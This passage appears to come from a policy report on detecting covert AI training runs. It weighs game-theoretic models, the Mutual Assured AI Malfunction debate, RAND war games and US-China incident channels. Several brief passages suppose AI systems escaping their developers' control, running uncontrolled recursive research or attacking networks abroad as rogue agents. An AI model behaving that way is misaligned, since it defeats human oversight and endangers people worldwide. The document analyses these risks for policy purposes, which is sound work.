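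At an accuracy of 90%, the paper's formulas give a building rate of 11% of plays, down from 74%, and an attack rate of 18%, down from 73%. Mistaken attacks stay at about 8% of plays because there are now many more innocent countries to attack. In this cautious range, the building rate has the same formula as x in the small game, with the accuracy as the hit rate and one minus the accuracy as the false alarm rate.

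When intelligence is poor, a small improvement can make countries more likely to build a bomb. In the same example, raising the accuracy from 60% to 80% increases the rate at which high-cost countries build from 63% to 82%. The attacker already strikes after every report of "bomb", so better detection cannot make it strike more often after those reports. But the attacker does trust reports of "no bomb" more often, which helps a country whose bomb the detector has missed.

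Jelnov and colleagues also find that better intelligence on the attacker's side never hurts the suspected country, because it leads to fewer attacks. The suspected country could therefore benefit from leaking accurate information about itself. But better intelligence also makes it less willing to open its facilities, since it can rely on the attacker to see that it is innocent. If the same holds for AI, better outside detection could make countries less willing to accept inspections.

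Several of the assumptions look doubtful for covert training runs. One is that an attack always destroys the bomb, which rules out the equilibrium of mutual certainty described above. Another is that the suspected country cannot affect the accuracy of the intelligence, although the purpose of a covert project is to hide. The most serious problem is the assumption that the country can prove it has no bomb. A government that opened all its known data centres to inspectors would still not have proved that it had no others.

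*Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, a later paper by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018), allows for a country that has no bomb but wants to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. Its model also has an equilibrium in which a state may attack a country that the intelligence system has correctly cleared. A refusal to admit inspectors is then even harder to interpret, since the country may have something to hide, may be bluffing to deter an attack, or may want to be attacked.

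These models resemble *inspection games*, which economists use to study tax audits and pollution control. However, as Jelnov and colleagues note, an auditor can usually establish guilt before punishing anyone, while the attacker in their model has to act on suspicion. A treaty with follow-up inspections would make the AI problem more like the auditor's, which is easier.

### Watching a programme over time

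All the models so far involve a single decision. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a nuclear programme that develops over many periods while another state imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. Without an agreement to stop the programme, the observer watches and attacks only when the weapon seems imminent. The timing of the programme's advances and of their discovery depends on luck, so the observer may be surprised by a finished weapon or may start a war because it wrongly believes the programme is nearly finished.

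The model implies that the estimated time to completion of a nuclear programme should predict preventive war better than the programme's existence alone, and the historical evidence that Bas and Coe examine supports this. The implication would help explain why states that considered attacking a nuclear programme so often held back.

Waiting until the last moment to attack works only if intelligence arrives faster than the rival's programme progresses. Suppose, for illustration, that useful intelligence about a rival arrives at random, on average once a year. The chance of at least one such report would be over 99% during the six years that Syria's secret reactor lasted before its exposure, but only 24% during a 100-day training run. A government that waited in the same way with AI would usually learn nothing during the run, so it would have to attack earlier, on weaker evidence, or accept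 that it might be surprised.

In this model, the two sides don't fight once the weapon exists. Bas and Coe prove in a technical appendix that the observer then offers its rival terms just good enough for the rival to prefer them to war, and the rival accepts. The terms depend on how a war would go. If the finished weapon were an AI model that could defeat the observer outright, the observer would keep only the little that its rival would give up to avoid fighting. The prospect of such a peace gives the observer a strong reason to attack before the weapon is finished.

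In this framework, policies meant to stop proliferation can also encourage it. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes Bas and Coe's conclusion that better intelligence, the ability to strike, missile defence and sabotage may each discourage some states from seeking a weapon and encourage others. They recommend judging a policy by its likely effect on each potential proliferator.

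Bas and Coe find that a deal to stop a programme is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the observer believes it is close to success. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate conflict rather than of sanctions, but it has to offer the proliferator more. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore refuse an early one and keep working. For AI, the time for a late deal might be very short. If a run takes 100 days and the observer recognises it halfway through, the two governments would have about seven weeks to negotiate.

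### When a state benefits from doubt

A state may also want its rivals to be unsure about what it has. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction, faces a big power, and can refuse inspections. The small power's cost of building a weapon varies, and it may be irrational enough to hand weapons to terrorists. The big power may be peaceful and never attack, aggressive and always attack, or opportunistic, in which case it will attack a weak opponent but hold back from a rational one that probably has the weapons.

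If a small power can deter the opportunist by refusing inspections and leaving its arsenal in doubt, it gains less by building the weapon, so fewer weapons exist. But this ambiguity also leads to harmful mistakes, and it does not always protect the small power from attack. Baliga and Sjöström find that non-binding messages between the two sides can bring about inspections when these are most valuable to the big power. "Tough" messages that make inspections more likely must also imply a greater risk that weapons spread, since otherwise the sender would have a reason to use them whatever its real situation.

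The opportunist's motive is the opposite of the attacker's in Jelnov and colleagues' model, who strikes because a weapon may exist. Greater uncertainty can therefore have opposite effects on proliferation. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, it makes the small power less likely to build. In Jelnov and colleagues' model, less accurate intelligence makes building more likely, unless accuracy was already below the cut-off, in which case it makes building less likely.

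The stage of the project determines which of the two better describes AI. A government worried about a rival's unfinished run has a reason to strike before the run is complete. If the rival may already have a model that can break into command networks, the government might be deterred. The rival could therefore gain by hinting at such a model without training it. A state with no covert run could then have a reason to behave suspiciously, and its rivals would raise more false alarms.

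### Models of the AI race

The best-known models of AI competition concern how fast countries develop the technology, and most of them do not include attacks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by R because of the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the country that keeps the baseline pace develops AGI with probability z, which is below one half.

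Accelerating against a cautious rival gains a country (0.5 − z)(A − B) and costs it R. The comparison between the two determines what kind of game the countries are playing. To take invented numbers, let A be 100, B be 20 and z be 0.3, so that the gain from accelerating is 16:

- If R is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both end up with 50, although mutual caution would have given them 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
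- If R is 30, a country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious too. Mutual caution is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, which gives each of them 30. The problem is now one of coordination, and each side needs confidence in the other.

In a second version, the countries choose repeatedly, and AGI may arrive in any round. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings high returns in the meantime. In the first example, if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each round, the yearly or monthly returns from caution need to exceed those from accelerating alone by only about 0.3. If the chance is 50%, the gap needs to be 6. Countries can also agree to be cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good.

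That last arrangement requires each country to see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that punishment works only if countries can detect violations, but their model leaves out detection and gives both countries the same information about benefits, risks and probabilities. It also has no strikes and treats the two countries as identical. The model therefore shows why detection would be valuable, but it can't be used to estimate how good detection needs to be.

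In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the more hopeful of the two cases, starting from the premise used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They reason that if this is true, losing control of the superintelligence would threaten the owner's survival, and so would a war that a rival might start to prevent that advantage. Informed and rational states would then prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state racing for superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win.

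Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required". Their case for verification makes another strong assumption, that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the "dead zone" because they judged military AI to be hard to distinguish from civilian AI and AI to be integrated into the economy. A single huge run may be easier to distinguish than military AI in general, but one hidden inside a commercial cloud site would be hard to tell apart from the civilian work there and would share its infrastructure.

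*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, does include sabotage and strikes. Its first game is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. Cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control have the opposite effect and could create conditions for cooperation.

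In both RAND studies, shared danger can support restraint, but repeated play helps restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model and harms it in Root's. Repetition does not guarantee cooperation because the result depends on the payoffs and on what each country can still do after the other has cheated.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses "pre-emption" differently, to mean deploying AGI before a rival does. In its model, waiting does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, because the rival may deploy anyway and both countries would suffer the result. The size of the potential disaster therefore does not affect how large the prize must be before a country deploys, unlike the damage from retaliation in a nuclear standoff. This result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the risk, which would no longer hold if both sides agreed to wait and had some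 way to check that the other was complying.

Of these AI models, only Root's includes attacks on a rival, and RAND's summary does not list imperfect detection as part of the model. The nuclear models are the closest available guide to how a state would decide whether to strike after an uncertain alarm.

### Knowing how close a rival is

Detecting a covert run may also reveal how advanced a rival is, and that knowledge can be dangerous. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams racing to build AI can improve their chances of winning by cutting corners on safety. If the teams are hostile enough to one another, a disaster becomes more likely as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

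*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), traces this result to two extreme assumptions in the older model, that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues make the outcome of the race partly a matter of luck and let the loser's carelessness contribute to the danger. They then compare three situations: neither side knows either side's capabilities, each side knows only its own, or each side knows both.

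When rivals know exactly where they both stand, they compete less if they are far apart, which makes the race safer, but they have more reason to skimp on safety if they are nearly level. The added danger outweighs the benefit only when a small lead is highly decisive. In less decisive races, full public knowledge is often safer than leaving each side to guess the other's position. In every case, the danger grows with the loser's share of responsibility for safety, partly because a side that is behind takes more risks and partly because each side leaves safety to the other.

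This model is about the danger of an accident, while the strike games are about the danger of an attack. Their implications can conflict for a government deciding what to reveal about a covert run it has found. Announcing the discovery shows the rival how good the government's detection is, which deters later runs in the small game. But it may also show both governments that they are almost level, which gives each a reason to shorten its safety tests if they believe that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive.

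## Expert assessments and war games on deterrence by sabotage

Policy analysts who debate attacking a rival's AI programme mostly argue about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed the theory in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Critics have disputed nearly every step of the theory, and its defenders have replied to most of these critics in print.

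### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state. Its advantage would come from inventing and building new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and it might eventually find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its promises. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

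"Superintelligence Strategy" treats an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, as the most dangerous development. It argues that a state that started one could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, but could also lose control of the result and endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Other states therefore have a strong motive to interfere, and the paper concludes that a state that bids for an AI monopoly should expect them to disable its project before it is finished.

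According to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, deterrence by sabotage already exists and needs no treaty, because sabotage is fairly easy. Frontier AI depends on expensive hardware in data centres that are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, MIRI researcher David Abecassis asks why, if this is so, nobody has seen states threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects, beyond restricting exports. It may be that no project has yet frightened a rival enough, or that covert sabotage has happened and stayed secret.

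*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, predicts that states would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, move on to covert interference with training runs and then to open cyberattacks, and only later bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder actions gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious.

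The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, so it needs only to recognise that somebody has attacked it. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival's project is complete, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the deterrent is the risk of losing the project. Even if that is right, the saboteur still has to recognise a dangerous project while it is under way.

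Under the original proposal, states would mainly monitor computing power, chips, data centres and what a rival's AI scientists are doing. They would also need to tell a destabilising project from a data centre that runs chatbots for consumers. To make this easier, the proposal recommends inspections, some of them assisted by AI, and talks about which activities each side would find intolerable. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

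### Progress that leaves few traces

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a government could judge how close a rival was to superintelligence by counting chips and buildings. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much, and none of them is visible in satellite images. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is pulling ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud service. In another, American spies miss a new model architecture, and China has superintelligence before anyone responds.

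His evidence is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than comparable American ones. Senior officials of two American administrations said it had surprised them. The case shows that an important advance can come from a project with modest hardware, but it is less useful as a test of detection because R1 was a commercial product that DeepSeek wanted people to notice. The officials' surprise also doesn't show whether an agency that had made DeepSeek a priority would have been surprised.

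Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than an agency can collect and interpret evidence, and that work is spread over many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone, each of which may have several sites. Arnold's third worry is that spying to learn a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its methods, so the observation that MAIM requires may increase tension. A rival that wanted to avoid sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information that understated its progress.

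Arnold thinks China could probably detect American training runs more easily than the United States could detect Chinese ones, because American laboratories are badly secured and an authoritarian state can watch its citizens more closely for foreign spies. Leading Chinese companies publish their models, which partly offsets this advantage. But a secret government project would publish nothing, so the United States might be more likely than China both to miss runs and to raise false alarms.

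Fear of error can also reinforce itself. Suppose each government believes its rival will attack if the rival thinks superintelligence is near. A government that believes its own project is close to success may then attack first to protect it. Its rival can reason the same way, so both have less time to check whether an alarm is real.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely. They argue that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so it is not an objection to the theory. They say MAIM would reduce the danger through inspections and agreed limits.

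This leaves part of the objection unanswered, because MAIM also requires governments to change what they regard as normal. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become "more accepting" of efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects. If that happened, sabotage would have milder diplomatic consequences, so states would attack more readily and make more mistaken attacks unless detection also improved. Their defence works for the version of MAIM that includes inspections, but it is much less persuasive for the minimal version, in which each side relies on its own spies.

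### A red line that rivals can see in time

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, which he draws from the wider literature. Three concern the red line, the point at which one state promises to act. A rival must be unable to reach the dangerous capability without crossing the line, other states must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and everyone must understand where the line is.

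Hendrycks has suggested a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line for sabotage. Abecassis objects that this is as late as anyone could react. The same systems might write ordinary software one week and improve their successors the next, with no change visible from outside. A state could also approach the line gradually. If AI systems did 20% of a laboratory's research one year, 50% the next and 80% the year after, no single increase would stand out as the time to bomb the laboratory.

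Moving the line back to an earlier stage, such as training a model capable of automated research, creates other problems. A model trained to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a ban on one would also restrict the other. A foreign government would have to judge from a distance whether a model crosses the line, though even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training is over.

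The MAIM proposal is also circular about how states would obtain better information. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can only threaten to punish what it can detect, and it needs the inspections to detect it. Abecassis sees one way around this, threatening assets that have no clear connection to dangerous AI, but he regards that as close to blackmail.

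Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold. They add that if talks fail to make a limit clear, a small act of sabotage can do so.

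The cyberattack example fits AI badly in one respect. A government whose power grid has collapsed knows that something has happened, even if it never said exactly what would provoke it. With a covert training run, the observer may be unsure both where the line is and whether the rival has crossed it. Vagueness about where the line is can make a rival cautious, but uncertainty about whether it has been crossed tends to produce false alarms. If the observer responded to a false alarm with a small act of sabotage, an innocent rival would learn only that it was under attack.

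Abecassis would prefer to draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which would be much easier to monitor. He admits that everyone would then have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, and gives his own probability for each:

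- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. By his own definitions, however, the first two claims are enough for a six-month delay, which makes the chance of one 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. All three probabilities are one analyst's judgement, and they concern an American project that China can more or less see. The second would presumably be lower for a hidden project.

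A Chinese threat to attack American data centres might not be credible. China might fear that an attack on American soil would escalate, or might expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. Attacking civilian data centres is also far outside what governments now consider acceptable. American officials might recall the many "final warnings" China has issued without much consequence, and assume it was bluffing again. Even a government that believed the threat might refuse to yield for fear of looking weak.

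However, Delaney thinks gradual escalation could convince a doubter, since China would not have to go straight from speeches to missile strikes. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. China might also offer to restrain its own programme, which would make it easier for an American president to agree to a joint slowdown.

Hendrycks and Khoja place more weight on existing institutions. Intelligence services and military cyber units prepare to spy on and disrupt a rival's technology even when little is at stake, so they would not need a new doctrine before planning attacks on data centres. This is a good reason to expect such plans. A leader deciding whether to use them would still have to consider retaliation, and a rival could infer very little about that decision from the existence of a plan.

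### Whether sabotage would stop a project

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that four are missing for AI: a clear red line, visible preparations, attacks that can be traced to their source, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means to retaliate would survive, whether retaliation would almost certainly succeed, and whether it would be hard to lose control of the weapon.

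Their doubt that sabotage would succeed applies to covert runs, since the owner could move the work to another site, perhaps underground, and resume it from a saved copy. Abecassis adds that developers monitor training closely, so they may notice interference long before a run ends. He also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached.

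Sabotage that usually works may still fail to deter. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), an early RAND commentary on MAIM, makes the related point that a state that gives up its programme under threat loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well carry on. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that success would be worth 100 times the cost of trying and that sabotage works nine times in ten. The expected value of trying is then ten times its cost. To change that calculation, the saboteur would have to threaten something besides the project, and Abecassis warns that such wider punishment is more likely to lead to war.

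The United States might be able to deter rivals from sabotaging its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres, protect them better, and make its progress harder for rivals to assess. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear limits.

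Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison with nuclear deterrence unhelpful, since MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They also give it a more modest goal, which is to delay superintelligence for some years until states can verify an agreement. A rival that pressed on anyway would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, another defender of MAIM argues that stealing a model's weights also counts as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

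Stealing the model has some appeal because theft kills nobody and might go unnoticed. But it would also give a second government a dangerous model, and Delaney doubts that China has enough computing power to keep up even with the same model. The simulated strikes described earlier caused delays of roughly one to five years, and only when they hit a whole national industry. Abecassis and the defenders of MAIM mostly agree that sabotage would delay a determined state rather than stop it.

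### When leaders might choose preventive war

Participants in the debate over MAIM take for granted that leaders would be frightened enough to act. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined that assumption for RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assume rapid progress towards AGI continues, identify the variables that affect the risk of preventive war, and apply them to three scenarios.

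A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that the pressure to attack depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. According to the passage quoted in Import AI, an attack is most likely if they expect AGI to bring both explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead.

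A leader has to treat the present as the last chance to act only if they believe a rival's lead will be large, sudden and permanent. A leader who expects slow change has time to try export controls, espionage or negotiation. One who expects to catch up within two years may prefer two years of weakness to a war.

Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms, but they conclude that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. A plausible explanation is that a state which already has AGI knows what it can do and may expect to win easily, while a state that is behind has to attack a stronger rival over a technology nobody has yet seen. MAIM mostly concerns this second case, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader.

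If they are right, a covert run may be most dangerous to the country conducting it after its rival has built AGI. CNAS (2026) divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. In the third phase, a government alerted to a rival's possible covert run would have a monopoly to protect and perhaps a new means of protecting it. Because the arrival of AGI may be hard to observe, that government might not be sure which phase it was in.

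RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about what AGI will be like could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is. A war would do immediate and obvious harm, whereas its benefit would be avoiding something that might never have happened. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders share that view, they may ignore a training run that would alarm an American strategist.

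In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a dilemma for anyone who advises governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could help leaders prepare, but the RAND findings suggest that leaders who accept the explanation are more likely to consider an attack. MAIM's defenders want security officials on both sides to understand the stakes, because a government's threat to sabotage superintelligence is credible only if that government fears superintelligence. The same fear would make it quicker to believe an alarm.

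### Restraint and resilience

Several RAND researchers prefer reducing the motive for an attack to threatening one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. States would avoid sudden bids for dominance, give rivals reason to trust that restraint, and make themselves harder to overwhelm in case a rival made such a bid anyway.

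Assurance is difficult because the promise has to hold after one side has become much stronger. Delaney mentions that the United States could make the promise more binding through the rules that govern its AI models. These could forbid the models to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a model without that rule. He suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check that the rule was in the model.

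Resilience depends less on trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A state with a secure second strike can ride out a nuclear attack, so it need not fire at the first warning. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these change. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster whichever way the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

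A state that followed this advice would depend much less on detection. A missed run would do less damage because some defences would already be in place, and a false alarm would require little more than checking them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a reason to make the same investments even if no rival ever trains in secret. Jackson measures success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and argues that countries prepared for failures will do better than others over time.

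The Rideout strategy and MAIM conflict over the protection of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because the projects' vulnerability keeps both sides in check. Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI industry so that an attack on it achieves less. Other states might see an American programme to disperse and protect data centres as sensible insurance or as preparation for a breakout.

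Securing a state's hospitals, power grid and nuclear command system should be less provocative. It gives rivals no new ability to attack and still leaves the state with less to fear from a covert run. Protecting nuclear command probably matters most. An article in Lawfare argues that nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI itself, remains the most important element of the race. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if it undermines deterrence, everyone is in serious danger whoever wins. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every warhead, since a state can isolate its command systems from outside networks.

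Hendrycks and Khoja's account of superintelligence implies an objection to the Rideout strategy. If one side can invent weapons much faster than the other can devise countermeasures, a defence that works now may be useless within months. Riding out an attack also does nothing to stop a careless developer from losing control of its own system. The strategy is therefore most convincing if AI gives its owner a large but not unlimited advantage, or if the defender's AI is never very far behind.

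### What happens in war games

War games let researchers watch people face simplified versions of these choices. The best-known one on this subject is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that it typically has four teams, representing technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. In 2024, the game's developers published findings based on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

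In the games, the companies generally raced each other. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Burdette and Demelash consider this the less likely of the two kinds of attack they discuss. The games are limited evidence against that view, because "sometimes" does not specify how often the attacks happened and the players knew that nobody would die.

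War games can deteriorate quickly. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one held in Paris and set in 2026, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers as players. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

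Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both programmes slowed but neither stopped. He had not yet come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges that his sample is limited. The pattern resembles the mutual sabotage in Root's game-theoretic model and counts against the hope that sabotage would lead to a negotiated halt.

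RAND has run a different kind of exercise, in which participants advise the American government after a crisis has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of sessions built around a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was available, which in turn depended on what each meant by AGI. Those who believed AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

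This finding is particularly relevant to false alarms. The usual procedures include meetings where a sceptical official can ask where the evidence came from. A group that believes it has a few days may skip these meetings, so the people most inclined to strike would also be the least likely to find out that the alarm was wrong.

In another exercise, from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, as it responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government attacked by an escaped AI system could easily suspect a rival of launching the attack, particularly if it already thought the rival was hiding a project.

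Results like these are better evidence of how a decision might go wrong than of how often it would. Players are rarely the people who would decide, they do not face the consequences, and many take part because they already take advanced AI seriously. The designers decide whether AGI arrives and what it can do, two of the main things real leaders would be unsure of. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators also rule on the effects of the players' moves. If they believe that chip controls make an invasion more likely, invasions will be more likely in the game, and running it 43 times does not correct the error if they are wrong.

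The games may even give a wrong picture of how cautious leaders would be. A player can order a missile strike out of boredom, whereas a president would hear from generals, lawyers and allies first. But a real leader would also be frightened, tired and under political pressure, which could lead to worse decisions.

War games would be more informative about detection if researchers varied the reliability of the evidence. They could give some groups an alarm from a source that is usually right, give others the same alarm from an unreliable source, and compare how often each set of groups attacks. Similar rates would suggest that players respond to the alarm and ignore its reliability. Even then, the difference between the two rates would be safer to rely on than the rates themselves.

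### Asking the other side

A government that receives an alarm can also ask its rival for an explanation. RAND researchers have argued that some cooperation between Washington and Beijing would help both avoid an unwanted war, but that it will not arise without deliberate diplomacy. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on superintelligence. Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

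Such a channel seems best suited to events that both governments want to contain. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking networks abroad, the country it came from could warn the other that the attack was not deliberate. That would address the attribution problem that troubled RAND's simulated committee. The warning would be believable partly because admitting the loss of control would be embarrassing.

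A suspected training run is hard to confirm or rule out by asking the government involved. Suppose American analysts find an unexplained site that draws 200 megawatts, and Beijing tells Washington that the site does weather forecasting. Both an innocent and a guilty government would say that, so the reply should hardly change anyone's estimate. An answer carries much information only if giving it would hurt a guilty government more than an innocent one. The obvious example is an invitation to visit the site.

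In the earlier example, an alarm left a 30% chance of a covert run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an innocent government would agree to a visit 80% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time. Agreement would lower the chance of a run to about 5%, even before the visit took place. Refusal would raise it to about 66%, just enough to make a strike look better than defence in that example. If innocent governments refused 70% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance only to about 36%.

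If governments routinely accepted visits, accepting or refusing one would therefore be more informative. This would clear more innocent governments but put any that refused for ordinary military reasons in greater danger. The two sides could reduce that danger by agreeing beforehand on less intrusive alternatives, such as a power meter at the site or a visit by inspectors from a third country.

Asking is also risky, because it reveals what the asking government's satellites or spies have found, and a guilty government could use the delay to copy its weights elsewhere. Washington might therefore not ask about the sites that worried it most. The channel would be most useful for the many weaker suspicions, where a government loses little by asking and has time to wait for an answer.
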